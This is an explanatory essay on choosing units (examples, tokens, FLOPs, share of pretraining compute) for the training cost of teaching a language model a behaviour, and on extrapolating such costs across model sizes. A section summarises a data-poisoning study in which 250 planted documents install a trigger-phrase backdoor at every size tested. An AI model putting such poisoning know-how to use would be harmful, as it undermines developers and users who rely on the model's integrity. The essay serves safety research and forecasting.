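# Choosing units for the cost of training a behaviour into a language model

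## What does it cost a model to acquire a behaviour?

The acquisition cost of a behaviour is the least training a language model needs, under the best recipe tried, to show that behaviour at a stated level. AI safety researchers care about this figure for behaviours that a developer has tried to keep out of a model, such as competent help with building a weapon. Almost anyone with a copy of the model could add such a behaviour if it took only a few hundred training examples, but very few could if it took a sizeable part of the effort that went into building the model. The figure also matters in ordinary commercial work, where somebody has to write and pay for the examples. Je and Raffel (2025), in *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning*, trained one 8-billion-parameter model on 30 harmless tasks and found that some took a few dozen examples to reach human-level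 accuracy and others took thousands.

### Training, in brief

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token. A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. The function's adjustable numbers are called parameters, or weights, and their count, N, is the usual measure of a model's size. Pretraining sets the weights from scratch by going through a very large body of text, D_pre tokens long, and repeatedly adjusting the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Fine-tuning is further training of the pretrained model on a much smaller dataset chosen for some purpose. D is the number of tokens used in fine-tuning before the behaviour appears.

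An example is one training item, either a document or a prompt with the answer the model should give. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) trained each behaviour on 1,000 examples, each consisting of a user's question and a response. If a model is trained on such a set three times, it sees 3,000 examples, but only 1,000 are unique. Anyone reporting "examples needed" should say which count they mean.

The training program takes a batch of B examples, computes which way to shift each weight to make the answers in that batch more probable, and then updates all the weights once. This update is called a gradient step, and a run of S steps uses S × B examples. How far the weights move at each step depends on the learning rate. Training is slow if the rate is too low, but if it is too high, the weights overshoot and the model can lose abilities it had. Learning rate and batch size are hyperparameters,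 which are settings that a person chooses and training does not change. A set of runs with different hyperparameters is called a sweep.

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication. FLOPs here are a count of operations, not a speed. Training takes roughly 6 FLOPs per parameter per token, so fine-tuning a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND FLOPs.

Full fine-tuning changes every weight. Many researchers save memory with LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which freezes the weights and trains a small addition to them:

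W′ = W + (α/r)BA

Here W is one of the model's frozen weight matrices, with m rows and n columns. B is m by r and A is r by n, so their product has the same shape as W, but together they hold only r(m + n) numbers. (This B is unrelated to batch size, for which the letter is also standard.) The inner dimension r is the rank, and α is a constant that scales what is added to W. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, rank 16 means training 131,072 numbers, where full fine-tuning would train 16.8 million.

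### Cost as a first crossing

Take a behaviour that nobody would object to: ending every reply with the words "The answer is" and then the answer. Start from a model that does not do this, fine-tune it on examples that do, and pause at intervals to test it on held-out questions, meaning questions kept out of the training data. The criterion is the score at which the behaviour counts as acquired. The run's cost is then the amount of training at the first test where the score reaches the criterion. With invented numbers, the record of such a run might look like this:

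| Examples seen | 0 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right format, short questions | 4% | 35% | 81% | 93% | 97% | 99% |
| Right format, questions in several parts | 1% | 12% | 40% | 71% | 88% | 94% |

On short questions, the model needs 128 examples to reach a criterion of 90% and 256 to reach 95%. On questions in several parts, it needs 512 examples to reach 90% and doesn't reach 95% by the end of the run, which gives only a lower bound on the cost. A starting model that had already been trained to give tidy answers might pass without further training, at a cost of zero. These figures can all be correct because "the cost of learning the format" has a definite value only for a given criterion, test and starting model.

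Real measurements also vary with the threshold chosen. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, held back the training signal for particular skills during pretraining, then restored it and counted the tokens needed to reach a fixed score. In one case they removed nearly all documents about the programming language Rust from the training text of a 7-billion-parameter model. After they restored the documents, the model closed half of its accuracy gap to an unfiltered model with 2.1% of the tokens that the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy from scratch. Closing three quarters of the gap took 3.4%, and closing nine tenths took 13%. The percentage therefore varies sixfold with the choice of threshold, and no threshold is obviously the right one.

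The test can also mix up two things that a model learns at different speeds, the wording of a reply and the correct answer. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, use almost exactly the format above as a toy case. The model learns the wording quickly, because there is little to it, but needs more data to get the answer right. A score over the whole reply therefore rises sharply early on for reasons unrelated to ability, so Donoway, Joren and colleagues recommend scoring only the tokens of the answer.

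The starting model also has a large effect on the cost. Marosi and Antal restored withheld facts about capital cities to six successive checkpoints (saved states of the weights) of a single 7-billion-parameter run. The last three checkpoints needed 15%, 11% and 1.8% of the tokens that learning from scratch takes, while the three earlier ones never reached the criterion. The model's score before the extra training hardly predicts the cost. Among 207 runs that began near the bottom of the scale, the starting score put 53% of pairs in the right order of cost, where chance would give 50%. In Marosi and Antal's chess experiments, models that had never had a skill needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens as models that had once had it and lost it, even from the same starting score.

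Training can elicit an ability that the model already has or teach it one that it lacks. Donoway and colleagues point out that a latent ability and an absent one can look identical in a test of what the model does now.

A first crossing can mislead because scores vary from test to test, so a run can reach the criterion by chance and then fall back. A model can also pass a narrow test after training has badly damaged its other abilities. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026), a single-author preprint, therefore requires the model to still meet the target at the next checkpoint and to keep its accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, within 2 points of where it started. Canale trains faults such as false answers out of models, but the definition also applies to acquiring a behaviour, since the model learns to give the true answer. Under these requirements, a model with half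 a billion parameters met its targets in only one of six runs, because it lost general ability as training went on.

### Why smaller models stand in for a large one

The forecasts that matter usually concern dangerous behaviours in large models, the one case where training in the behaviour to measure its cost is unattractive. The experiment would create a dangerous model, such as a leading model that gives good advice on weapons. Most outside researchers cannot run it anyway, because they have no access to the weights. It is also expensive, since a cost measurement needs many training runs. *BehaviorBench* (2026) applied one LoRA recipe to a model of 4 billion parameters and another of 70 billion, and the two runs took about 60 and 600 hours on Nvidia's A100 processors.

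Researchers studying dangerous behaviours turn to smaller open models, whose weights anyone can download, or train small ones of their own, and they often substitute a harmless behaviour that resembles the dangerous one. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medical knowledge as the substitute, in models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and say they lacked the resources to train models big enough to show dangerous capabilities. They filtered medicine out of the pretraining text, then fine-tuned the models on medical papers, as an adversary might, until they predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model did. This fine-tuning took a smaller share of pretraining compute for larger models.

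To get from a handful of small models to a large one, researchers fit a power law:

cost = k × N^b

where k and b are constants. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log(cost) = log k + b log N, which is the equation of a straight line. Plot cost against model size with both axes logarithmic and the points should fall along that line, with slope b, the scaling exponent. The idea comes from pretraining, where, as *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) summarises it, a model's prediction error falls broadly in proportion to N^−α. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, gives the practical attraction: one can estimate an improvement before paying for an expensive run.

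In another invented example, a model with 1 billion parameters needs 4,000 examples and one with 10 billion needs 2,000. The number of examples halves for each tenfold increase in size, so b is log₁₀(0.5), or about −0.30. If the same line holds for larger models, one with 100 billion parameters needs 1,000 examples and one with a trillion needs 500.

The last step, extrapolating the fitted line to larger models, is easy to do but hard to trust. If the true slope differs from the fitted one by 0.1, the forecast for a trillion-parameter model, a hundred times larger than the largest one measured, is off by a factor of about 1.6. Estimating the slope to within 0.1 is itself difficult, because Canale calculates that with five model sizes spread evenly over a hundredfold range, the measured costs can scatter by only about 11% around the line. The forecast also depends on the line staying straight.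 *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cautions that the link between pretraining loss and capability is not always predictable, or even monotonic, which is some reason to expect bends.

Less obviously, the slope depends on the criterion, just as a single cost does. Canale's target for truthfulness was at most 10% false answers. Before any corrective training, the smallest model gave 53% and the largest, at 72 billion parameters, gave 12%, so the largest had to improve by only 2 percentage points. When Canale instead asked each model to halve its own starting rate, the scaling exponent of the cost in FLOPs rose from 0.09 to 0.57. Larger models had seemed to learn more efficiently under the 10% target partly because they started closer to it.

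### The cheapest recipe

So far "the cost" has meant the cost of one run. But a run follows a recipe (this data, this learning rate, this batch size, LoRA or full fine-tuning), and a different recipe might have got there sooner. For a forecast about what somebody could do to a model, the relevant quantity is the minimum:

acquisition cost(N) = the smallest cost(R, N) over all recipes R

Nobody can try every training recipe, so the best run in a sweep gives only an upper bound on the cost of a behaviour, and the true minimum may be much lower. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* examines how few parameters one must train to reach a given performance. It finds that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the gain from full fine-tuning, and it presents such figures as upper bounds on the minimum. *Operationalising the Superficial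 Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) defines the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a target performance, which is also a minimum. Any program that reaches the target gives an upper bound on that length, but failing to find a shorter one is only weak evidence that none exists.

The training recipe can determine whether a model meets the criterion for a behaviour at all. Canale reanalysed public data from Howe and colleagues, who had trained text classifiers to withstand adversarial attacks, strings of text designed to make them misclassify. The criterion was that a strong attack should succeed at most 10% of the time. All 16 runs on the main task met it when the training examples came from that same strong attack, but no model of any size met it on any of the four tasks when the examples came from a weaker attack. A researcher who had only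 the weaker-attack recipe would have had no finite amount of training to report.

The bound holds apart from noise, which is considerable. Two runs with the same recipe can meet the criterion at different points because they use different seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in training. In Canale's work on sycophancy (the habit of agreeing with whatever view the user has stated), the single run at 72 billion parameters hovered around the target and met it only at the very end, which made the largest model's cost look high. Runs with two further seeds met it after 128 to 256 examples. Noise can also make the measured cost too low, so someone who tries fifty settings and keeps the lowest cost will sometimes keep a fluke. Searching less thoroughly at some model sizes than at others causes a more consistent error, because it skews the trend across sizes as well as raising the measured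 costs.

### Four units

So far, "amount of training" has meant examples in one place and tokens or FLOPs in another. Four units are common: examples, gradient steps, FLOPs, and the fraction of pretraining compute, which is the FLOPs spent on the further training divided by the FLOPs spent on pretraining the same model. Even for the same runs, the choice of unit can change whether larger models appear to need more or less training. In Canale's main reanalysis of the classifiers, which range from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, each tenfold increase in size reduced the examples needed to about 38% of the previous number but multiplied the FLOPs by about four. The fraction of pretraining compute fell to about 40% of its previous value.

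## Why can the same runs show a rising, flat or falling cost?

Canale's three trends for the text classifiers are the same measurement expressed in three units. A model ten times larger needed 38% as many examples, but each example passed through ten times as many parameters, so the FLOPs grew by a factor of 10 × 0.38 = 3.8. The fraction of pretraining compute fell by almost the same factor as the number of examples, as expected if models of every size were pretrained on about the same amount of text.

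### From tokens to the other units

Suppose that the tokens needed to reach the criterion follow a power law:

D = k × N^(−a)

Here a is positive when larger models learn from less data. With a = 0.3, a model with ten times the parameters needs half the tokens. Pretraining results give some reason to expect a positive value. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reports that larger models reach the same loss (the error in predicting the next token) with fewer tokens and fewer gradient steps. But fine-tuning towards a behaviour is a different task, and a could be zero or negative there.

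If the examples have the same average length for every model, the number of examples is D divided by a constant, so it has the same exponent, −a.

To get FLOPs for full fine-tuning, multiply by 6N. Kaplan and colleagues arrive at the 6 by counting two operations per parameter to process a token and roughly four more to work out how the weights should change. Then

FLOPs ≈ 6ND = 6k × N^(1−a)

The conversion raises the exponent by exactly one for every behaviour and every criterion. On a plot with logarithmic axes, it adds log N and a constant to the height of each point, which tilts the line upwards. If a is between 0 and 1, a line that sloped down now slopes up.

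The number of gradient steps is S = D/(B × t), where D is the number of training tokens, B is the number of examples per batch and t is the number of tokens per example. If B and t are the same at every model size N, steps scale as N^(−a), just as examples do. If larger models are given larger batches, the slope for steps will be different.

For the fraction of pretraining compute, both halves of the ratio contain the same 6N:

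fraction = 6ND / 6ND_pre = D / D_pre

For full fine-tuning, model size cancels out of the compute fraction, leaving the ratio of fine-tuning tokens to pretraining tokens (D_pre). How this fraction changes with model size N therefore depends on how the developer chose D_pre. If every size saw the same number of pretraining tokens, the fraction scales as N^(−a). If pretraining tokens grew in proportion to N, it scales as N^(−a−1). More generally, if D_pre grows as N^p, the fraction scales as N^(−a−p).

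The scaling exponents for a few values of a show how often the units point in different directions:

| As models grow, the tokens needed ... | a | Examples, and steps at a fixed batch | FLOPs | Fraction, if D_pre is the same for all | Fraction, if D_pre grows with N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rise | −0.5 | +0.5 | +1.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| stay the same | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| fall slowly | 0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
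| fall in proportion to size | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| fall faster than that | 1.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −2.5 |

FLOPs fall with size only in the bottom row. A model ten times larger uses fewer FLOPs only if it learns from less than a tenth of the data, so FLOPs tend to rise with size. The fraction of pretraining compute tends to fall. In the top row, larger models need more data and much more arithmetic, but the fraction in the last column still falls because pretraining compute grew faster than fine-tuning compute. Rathi and Radford report that restoring medical knowledge took a smaller share of pretraining compute in larger models, but that alone doesn't show whether those models needed fewer tokens.

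### A worked example

In this invented example, models with 1, 8 and 64 billion parameters need 4,000, 2,000 and 1,000 examples to reach some criterion, and each example is 500 tokens long. The number of examples halves with each eightfold increase in size, so a = log 2 / log 8 = 1/3.

| | 1B | 8B | 64B | Each eightfold increase in size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 4,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | halves it |
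| Tokens, D | 2 million | 1 million | 500,000 | halves it |
| Gradient steps, batch of 20 | 200 | 100 | 50 | halves it |
| FLOPs, 6ND | 1.2 × 10¹⁶ | 4.8 × 10¹⁶ | 1.9 × 10¹⁷ | multiplies it by 4 |
| Fraction, if every model saw 15 trillion tokens | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁸ | halves it |
| Fraction, if each saw 20 tokens per parameter | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.9 × 10⁻⁷ | divides it by 16 |

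Compared with the smallest model, the largest takes a quarter as much work for someone writing the examples by hand, but 16 times as much arithmetic for someone renting processors. Both comparisons are correct for the same runs because they measure different things.

The units also give the same forecast if converted properly. For a model with 512 billion parameters, the trend in examples gives 500 examples. The trend in FLOPs gives 7.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, and dividing that by 6N and then by 500 tokens per example also gives 500 examples.

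If someone has measured only one model and assumes that "the cost" stays the same for larger ones, their forecast depends on which unit they hold constant. Suppose they use the 1-billion-parameter model to forecast how many examples the 64-billion-parameter one needs. A constant number of examples gives 4,000. Constant FLOPs gives only about 63, because the same 1.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs are spread over 64 times as many parameters. A constant fraction of pretraining, at 20 pretraining tokens per parameter, gives 256,000. The highest and lowest forecasts differ by a factor of about 4,000, and the true figure in this example is 1,000.

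### 250 documents at every size

Researchers have made an assumption of this kind about data poisoning, which means planting documents in a model's training text so that the model learns a behaviour its developer did not intend. According to *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), earlier work on pretraining assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the text, such as 0.1%. That is 12 million tokens for a model trained on 12 billion, and 260 million for one trained on 260 billion. Under this assumption, large models look much harder to poison.

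Souly and colleagues tested a fixed number of documents instead. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents at random places in the text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount of text. They used three seeds for every combination, for a total of 72 models. The documents were meant to teach the model to write gibberish after a particular trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise, which is harmless enough to measure safely. They counted the behaviour as learned if the trigger raised perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is, by more than 50.

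The models did not learn the behaviour from 100 documents. Models of every size learned it from 250, and their perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training. The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them total 420,000 tokens. Souly and colleagues give the percentages for the smallest and largest models. The other two percentages and all the FLOPs below are calculated from their figures.

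| Model | Pretraining tokens | Planted documents that sufficed | Share of pretraining tokens | FLOPs spent on those documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600M | 12 billion | 250 | 0.0035% | 1.5 × 10¹⁵ |
| 2B | 40 billion | 250 | 0.00105% | 5.0 × 10¹⁵ |
| 7B | 140 billion | 250 | 0.0003% | 1.8 × 10¹⁶ |
| 13B | 260 billion | 250 | 0.00016% | 3.3 × 10¹⁶ |

The cost is flat when measured in documents, falls about 22-fold as a share of pretraining, and rises about 22-fold in FLOPs. This is the a = 0 row in the table of exponents, with pretraining tokens growing in proportion to N.

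Souly and colleagues tried only three document counts, so the final results place the requirement above 100 and no higher than 250 at each size. The requirement could therefore rise or fall by a factor of up to 2.5 over the 22-fold range of sizes, which puts the exponent a anywhere between about −0.3 and +0.3. (The invented example above, with a = 1/3, would be just too steep to fit.) The exponent for FLOPs then lies between 0.7 and 1.3, and the exponent for the share between −1.3 and −0.7. The rise in FLOPs and the fall in the share are both secure, but mainly because N and D_pre grew 22-fold by design. The experiment was needed to measure how the required number of documents changes with size, and its results don't settle whether that number rises, falls or stays flat.

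Tests during training narrow the gap somewhat. Models of different sizes showed the behaviour after seeing similar numbers of planted documents. In the runs with 500 planted documents, the ranges across seeds overlapped for all model sizes throughout training.

The flat trend might combine two effects that partly cancel. Larger models may learn the behaviour faster, but they were also trained on more ordinary text, which might dilute the planted documents and slow learning. In the 600-million-parameter runs with half and double the text, 250 documents made up 0.007% and 0.00175% of the tokens respectively, and worked about equally well. In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on a mixture of planted and ordinary examples. When they increased the ordinary examples from 1,000 to 100,000, the number of planted examples still largely determined success.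 Dilution therefore seems to matter little, at least for these behaviours, so a percentage is a poor way to state how much planted data is needed.

### Flat in one test, falling in another

A study of medical German has the same structure but no attacker. In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) trained eight models from two generations of the Qwen family, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on up to 9.5 billion tokens of German medical text. They used the same batch size and learning rate throughout and saved each model 18 times during training. They blended each saved version's weights with those of the original model, then tested the result in two ways. The first test was a set of multiple-choice exams. In the second, a separate language model compared the blended model's free-text answers with the original model's and picked the better one.

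Doll and colleagues fitted a curve that levels off to each record and read off the number of tokens needed to reach 90% of the total gain. For the free-text comparison in the older Qwen generation, this was 1.6 billion tokens at 0.5 billion parameters, 2.4 billion at an intermediate size and 1.2 billion at 7 billion parameters. These figures are too uncertain to show a clear trend. All models used the same batch size, so the number of gradient steps shows no clear trend either. If we multiply the token counts by the training FLOPs per token derived from their table, the 7-billion-parameter model needed about 15 times as much computation as the smallest one.

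For multiple-choice accuracy in the newer generation, the tokens needed fell from 6.3 billion at 0.6 billion parameters to 4.4 billion at 4 billion and 2.6 billion at 8 billion. This gives a value of about one third for a, but the FLOPs still rose about sevenfold, again mostly because of N. The decline in tokens is suggestive at best, because the intervals around these estimates also overlap and the curve for one size was too noisy to fit.

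The criterion, 90% of a model's own gain, is a different score for each model and doesn't measure how large the gain was. The 8-billion-parameter model barely improved on the multiple-choice exams, so reaching 90% of its gain quickly means little. Changing the unit doesn't fix this, because the FLOPs and the fraction are both calculated from D and inherit any defect in it.

### When larger models need fewer FLOPs

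The cases so far all have a below 1, but it can be higher. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) examines reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, on mathematics problems. At equal compute, the larger models generally reached a lower test loss than the smaller ones. A model that is ahead at every compute budget also needs fewer FLOPs to reach any given loss. But a 32-billion-parameter model was at first ahead of the 72-billion-parameter one at equal compute, because the smaller model could fit in more training steps. Within one family of models, the FLOPs needed can therefore fall with size and then rise.

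A standard formula for pretraining shows how a single smooth process can produce such a turn. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, write the loss as

L = L₀ + u/N^α + v/D^β

where L₀ is error that no model can remove, the second term is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the third is the penalty for having seen too little text. The constants u and v set the size of the penalties. Fix a target loss L* and solve for the tokens needed:

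D = [v / (L* − L₀ − u/N^α)]^(1/β)

At or below some model size N_min, the penalty for size uses up the whole allowance L* − L₀, so no amount of text is enough to reach L*. Just above N_min, a few extra parameters greatly reduce the amount of text needed, D. For very large models, the size penalty is negligible and D levels off at a constant. D therefore does not follow a power law in N.

The exponents Huang and colleagues quote, α = 0.46 and β = 0.51, give the local value of a, the slope at one particular model size. It is about 2.4 at twice N_min (the smallest size that can succeed), 1 at four times, 0.5 at ten times and 0.1 at a hundred times. FLOPs therefore fall until the model is about four times N_min, and rise after that. The number of examples needed keeps falling, but ever more slowly.

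The formula describes pretraining loss, so applying it to a fine-tuned behaviour is only an analogy, but it suggests one way that extrapolating from small models can go wrong. A straight line through the points at 2 and 10 times N_min has an a of about 1.06. Extended to 100 times N_min, the line predicts less than a sixth of the tokens that the formula gives. The forecast in FLOPs is too low by the same factor, because both token counts are multiplied by the same 6N.

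A model smaller than N_min never reaches the criterion on a given training mixture, so it has no finite cost to convert, whether in examples, steps, FLOPs or any other unit. Huang and colleagues also pretrained models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens, with small artificial tasks mixed in at controlled frequencies. Only the larger models learned the rare tasks. They attribute this to interference, in which updates from common text overwrite what a small model has just learned from a rare example. They do not conclude that small models are incapable of such tasks, and concentrated training afterwards might still teach them. But leaving the models that failed on the mixture out of the fit hides the steepest part of the cost curve.

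### Comparisons that survive a change of unit

For a single pretrained model, N and D_pre are fixed, so tokens, FLOPs and the fraction differ only by constant factors. If one behaviour takes three times as many tokens as another under full fine-tuning, its FLOPs and fraction are also three times as large. The same holds when comparing two recipes for one behaviour.

Examples and steps are less reliable even here. Suppose a model learns a writing style from 1,000 examples of 100 tokens each, and a body of facts from 200 documents of 2,000 tokens each. The facts took a fifth as many examples but four times as many tokens. A ranking by examples carries over to FLOPs only if the examples have similar lengths. For a ranking by steps to carry over, the batch sizes must match too. Comparing fractions of pretraining also requires the same pretrained model, not just one of the same size. Two models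 with 8 billion parameters, one trained on 2 trillion tokens and the other on 15 trillion, could learn a behaviour from the same 1,000 examples and have fractions that differ by a factor of 7.5.

Describing the training cost of a single model in whichever unit one prefers is common and harmless. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) puts the reinforcement learning of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, at 100,000 processor-hours, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. Both figures describe the same training, but they give different estimates for a model with ten times the pretraining compute. Keeping the hours fixed gives 100,000 again, while keeping the percentage fixed gives a million.

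The slope of cost against model size depends on the unit, because converting from tokens adds 1 to the slope for FLOPs and −p for the fraction of pretraining compute. The added term is the same for every behaviour measured on the same models, so the difference between two behaviours' slopes doesn't change. Suppose a behaviour that the developer tried to suppress takes ten times as many tokens to train as an ordinary one at 1 billion parameters, and five times as many at 64 billion. The ratios are also ten and five in FLOPs and in fractions of pretraining compute. A claim that the suppressed behaviour is easier to train in larger models, relative to an ordinary one, therefore holds in all three units, but a claim that its own cost falls with model size depends on the unit.

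Converting the cost from examples to FLOPs also leaves the curvature unchanged, since on log-log axes it only adds a straight line to the curve. But it does change how well a line seems to fit. Suppose the number of examples needed is unrelated to model size, and noise scatters the measurements by about 25%. With five model sizes spread evenly over a hundredfold range, a line fitted to the examples will explain, on average, only about a quarter of the variation, and that by chance. When each cost is multiplied by 6N, a new fit explains about 98%. The second plot looks like a scaling law only because model size is now a factor in every cost.

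## What does a count of examples measure?

A researcher who reports that a model needed "1,000 examples" may mean unique examples or examples seen, including repeats, and either count can represent very different amounts of text. Total tokens include everything the model processes, including prompts, and FLOPs depend on this count. Tokens that carry loss are those whose prediction errors the training program uses to update the weights. In fine-tuning on prompts with answers, usually only the answer tokens carry loss, while in training on plain documents, every token does.

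Here are three invented datasets of 1,000 examples each:

| | Short questions, brief answers | Questions about long contracts, brief answers | Long articles with summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per prompt | 40 | 4,990 | 4,500 |
| Tokens per answer | 10 | 10 | 500 |
| Total tokens, one pass | 50,000 | 5 million | 5 million |
| Tokens that carry loss, one pass | 10,000 | 10,000 | 500,000 |

The contracts have a hundred times as many tokens as the short questions, but the same number of tokens that carry loss. The articles have as many total tokens as the contracts, but 50 times as many that carry loss. Three passes over the data would triple the figures in the last two rows.

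Lagasse, Kierans and colleagues (2025), in *A Scaling Law for Token Efficiency in LLM Fine-Tuning*, argue that total tokens are too crude a measure of fine-tuning data because the number of examples and their average length both matter. But their fitted law predicts accuracy from model size and "volume", the number of examples times their average length in tokens, which equals the total token count. The law therefore gives the same accuracy for 1,000 examples of 500 tokens as for 10,000 examples of 50.

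Two datasets can match on all these counts and still teach different amounts. *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (2026) says they may differ in diversity, redundancy, quality and relevance to the task, and recommends that researchers report how they selected their data along with the number of tokens. *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) raises the same problem for a method in which a small model writes a response and a stronger one supplies a training signal at every token. A response of 1,000 tokens yields 1,000 signals, but many may push the weights in nearly the same direction, and others may reflect quirks of that one response.

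### Do larger models need fewer examples?

Larger models need fewer examples in pretraining. Kaplan and colleagues found that sample efficiency improved by a factor of almost 100 between the smallest possible model and a very large one. They calculated this for training in small batches, which uses the fewest examples. Their standard full-length run processed about 131 billion tokens from a dataset of 23 billion, or nearly six passes, so the count is of examples seen, including repeats.

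Most of that hundredfold improvement comes from the bottom of the size range. In the formula that Kaplan and colleagues fitted, the examples needed to reach a target loss L* are proportional to

[L* − (N_c/N)^0.076]^(−1/0.76)

where N_c is a constant. Like the formula of Huang and colleagues, this one has a minimum model size and bends above it. Going from 2 to 10 times this minimum size cuts the examples needed by a factor of 4.5. Going from 10 to 100 times cuts them by 2.2, and from 100 to 1,000 times by only 1.5. The figure of "almost 100" therefore depends heavily on how small the smallest model was.

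Fine-tuning starts from a model that has already learned a great deal, and Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, tried to express that head start as an amount of data. They pretrained models on ordinary text, fine-tuned them on Python code, and recorded the loss on held-out Python. They then worked out how much additional Python a model of the same size would have needed to reach that loss from random weights. They call this quantity the effective data transferred, D_T, and found that it follows

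D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

where D_F is the size of the fine-tuning dataset in characters. D_F counts unique data, because each model made as many passes as helped it and stopped at the best point. After pretraining on text, k was 1.9 × 10⁴, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38. After pretraining on an equal mix of text and code in other languages, k was 2.1 × 10⁵, α was 0.096 and β was again 0.38.

In one case, they fine-tuned a model with 40 million parameters on 300,000 characters of Python, and D_T was about 1,000 times D_F. The fitted formula gives about 475 times, so it can be off by a factor of two even for a model they trained. The formula applies only when fine-tuning data is scarce. With plenty of Python, their smallest models did better when trained from scratch than after pretraining.

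With β at 0.38, a model ten times larger gets 2.4 times as much effective data from the same fine-tuning set. D_T compares each fine-tuned model with a from-scratch model of its own size, so this factor is not a measure of how much less fine-tuning data a larger model needs. A small model and a large one that both have a D_T of 100 million characters may have reached quite different losses. Comparing the data needed across sizes requires a fixed loss, and therefore a second formula for how from-scratch loss depends on size and data, but Hernandez and colleagues did not find a good one for Python.

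In one special case, the formula does show how the fine-tuning data needed to reach a given loss changes with model size. If from-scratch models are so short of data that extra parameters don't help them, an equal D_T means an equal loss. Solving for D_F then gives an amount of data that scales as N^(−β/α). For models pretrained on text, the exponent is about −2.1, so a model ten times larger would need about 130 times less Python. For models pretrained on the mix, the exponent is about −4, and the reduction would be about 9,000-fold. Such large reductions seem unlikely to continue over a wide range of sizes. They arise because the calculation divides by α, which is small, so a modest error in α changes the forecast enormously.

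Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, do compare models of different sizes directly. They pretrained bilingual models with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 billion parameters, then fine-tuned them for translation and summarisation on between 8,000 and 25 million examples, depending on the task and method. They propose a joint law for the resulting loss:

L = A / (N^x × D_F^y) + E

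D_F is now the number of fine-tuning examples, and A, E, x and y are constants fitted to each task and method. For a fixed target loss, the number of examples needed scales as N^(−x/y), a pure power law with a = x/y. Zhang and colleagues report that x is clearly larger than y for LoRA and for prompt tuning, which trains only a short string of numbers placed before the input. In those cases a is above 1, so the number of examples needed would fall faster than model size rises. For full fine-tuning, y is often much larger, which lowers a.

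This is the most favourable evidence here for a straight line in examples, but the straightness comes from the choice of formula. Zhang and colleagues also tried an additive law, in which model size and data each add a separate penalty to the loss. It gives a curve that levels off, like the pretraining formulas. On English-to-German translation, the average error on held-out results for model size was 0.0048 for the multiplicative law and 0.0079 for the additive one. With LoRA alone, the additive law was marginally better, at 0.0045 against 0.0047. The choice of law therefore rests on small differences in error, but it determines whether the forecast for a much larger model follows a straight line or a curve.

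The test of extrapolation was also short. Zhang and colleagues fitted the law to four sizes and held out the 16-billion-parameter models. Some predictions for those models missed badly, particularly with LoRA and prompt tuning on English-to-Chinese translation. They attribute the misses to the small number of sizes and an unstable pretraining run for the 16-billion-parameter model. Both explanations are plausible, and anyone extrapolating from a handful of open models faces the same two problems.

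The constants also vary a lot by task, and Je and Raffel show how much example counts can vary even for a single model. They fine-tuned it on seven dataset sizes from 50 to 5,000 examples and rescaled accuracy so that 0 was the starting score and 1 the best attainable. They define a task's data efficiency as the average height of the curve of rescaled accuracy against dataset size. A task scores close to 1 if the model masters it after 50 examples, and much lower if accuracy improves only near 5,000. Tasks with similar starting accuracy often had very different data efficiencies.

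Je and Raffel also predict data efficiency without the fine-tuning runs. They take 32 labelled examples on which the model has low confidence, compute the direction in which each would move the weights, and measure how well the directions agree. This agreement correlated with data efficiency at 0.675, and predictions based on it had an average error of 8.6%. This may be because when examples move the weights in the same direction, learning from one helps with the others, so a few are enough. The method can't replace a measured first crossing, because it assumes that every task's curve has the same one-parameter shape. Their main experiments also use only one model, so they don't show a trend across model sizes.

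### Counting bits instead of examples

Since examples vary so much in what they teach, another option is to measure the information a model takes from them. Donoway and colleagues do this with a quantity called excess description length (EDL). It relies on a standard result from information theory, which is that encoding the correct answer takes −log₂ p bits if the model gives that answer a probability p. An answer with a probability of 1/2 takes 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/16 takes 4.

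To calculate EDL, we first record how many bits it takes to encode the first answer in the training set using the model before it has been trained on the task. We then train the model on that example, record how many bits it takes to encode the second answer using the updated model, and continue to the end of the first pass. The total is the number of bits needed to send all the answers to someone who already has the questions, the starting model and the training program. We don't need to send the updated weights because the receiver can repeat each update.

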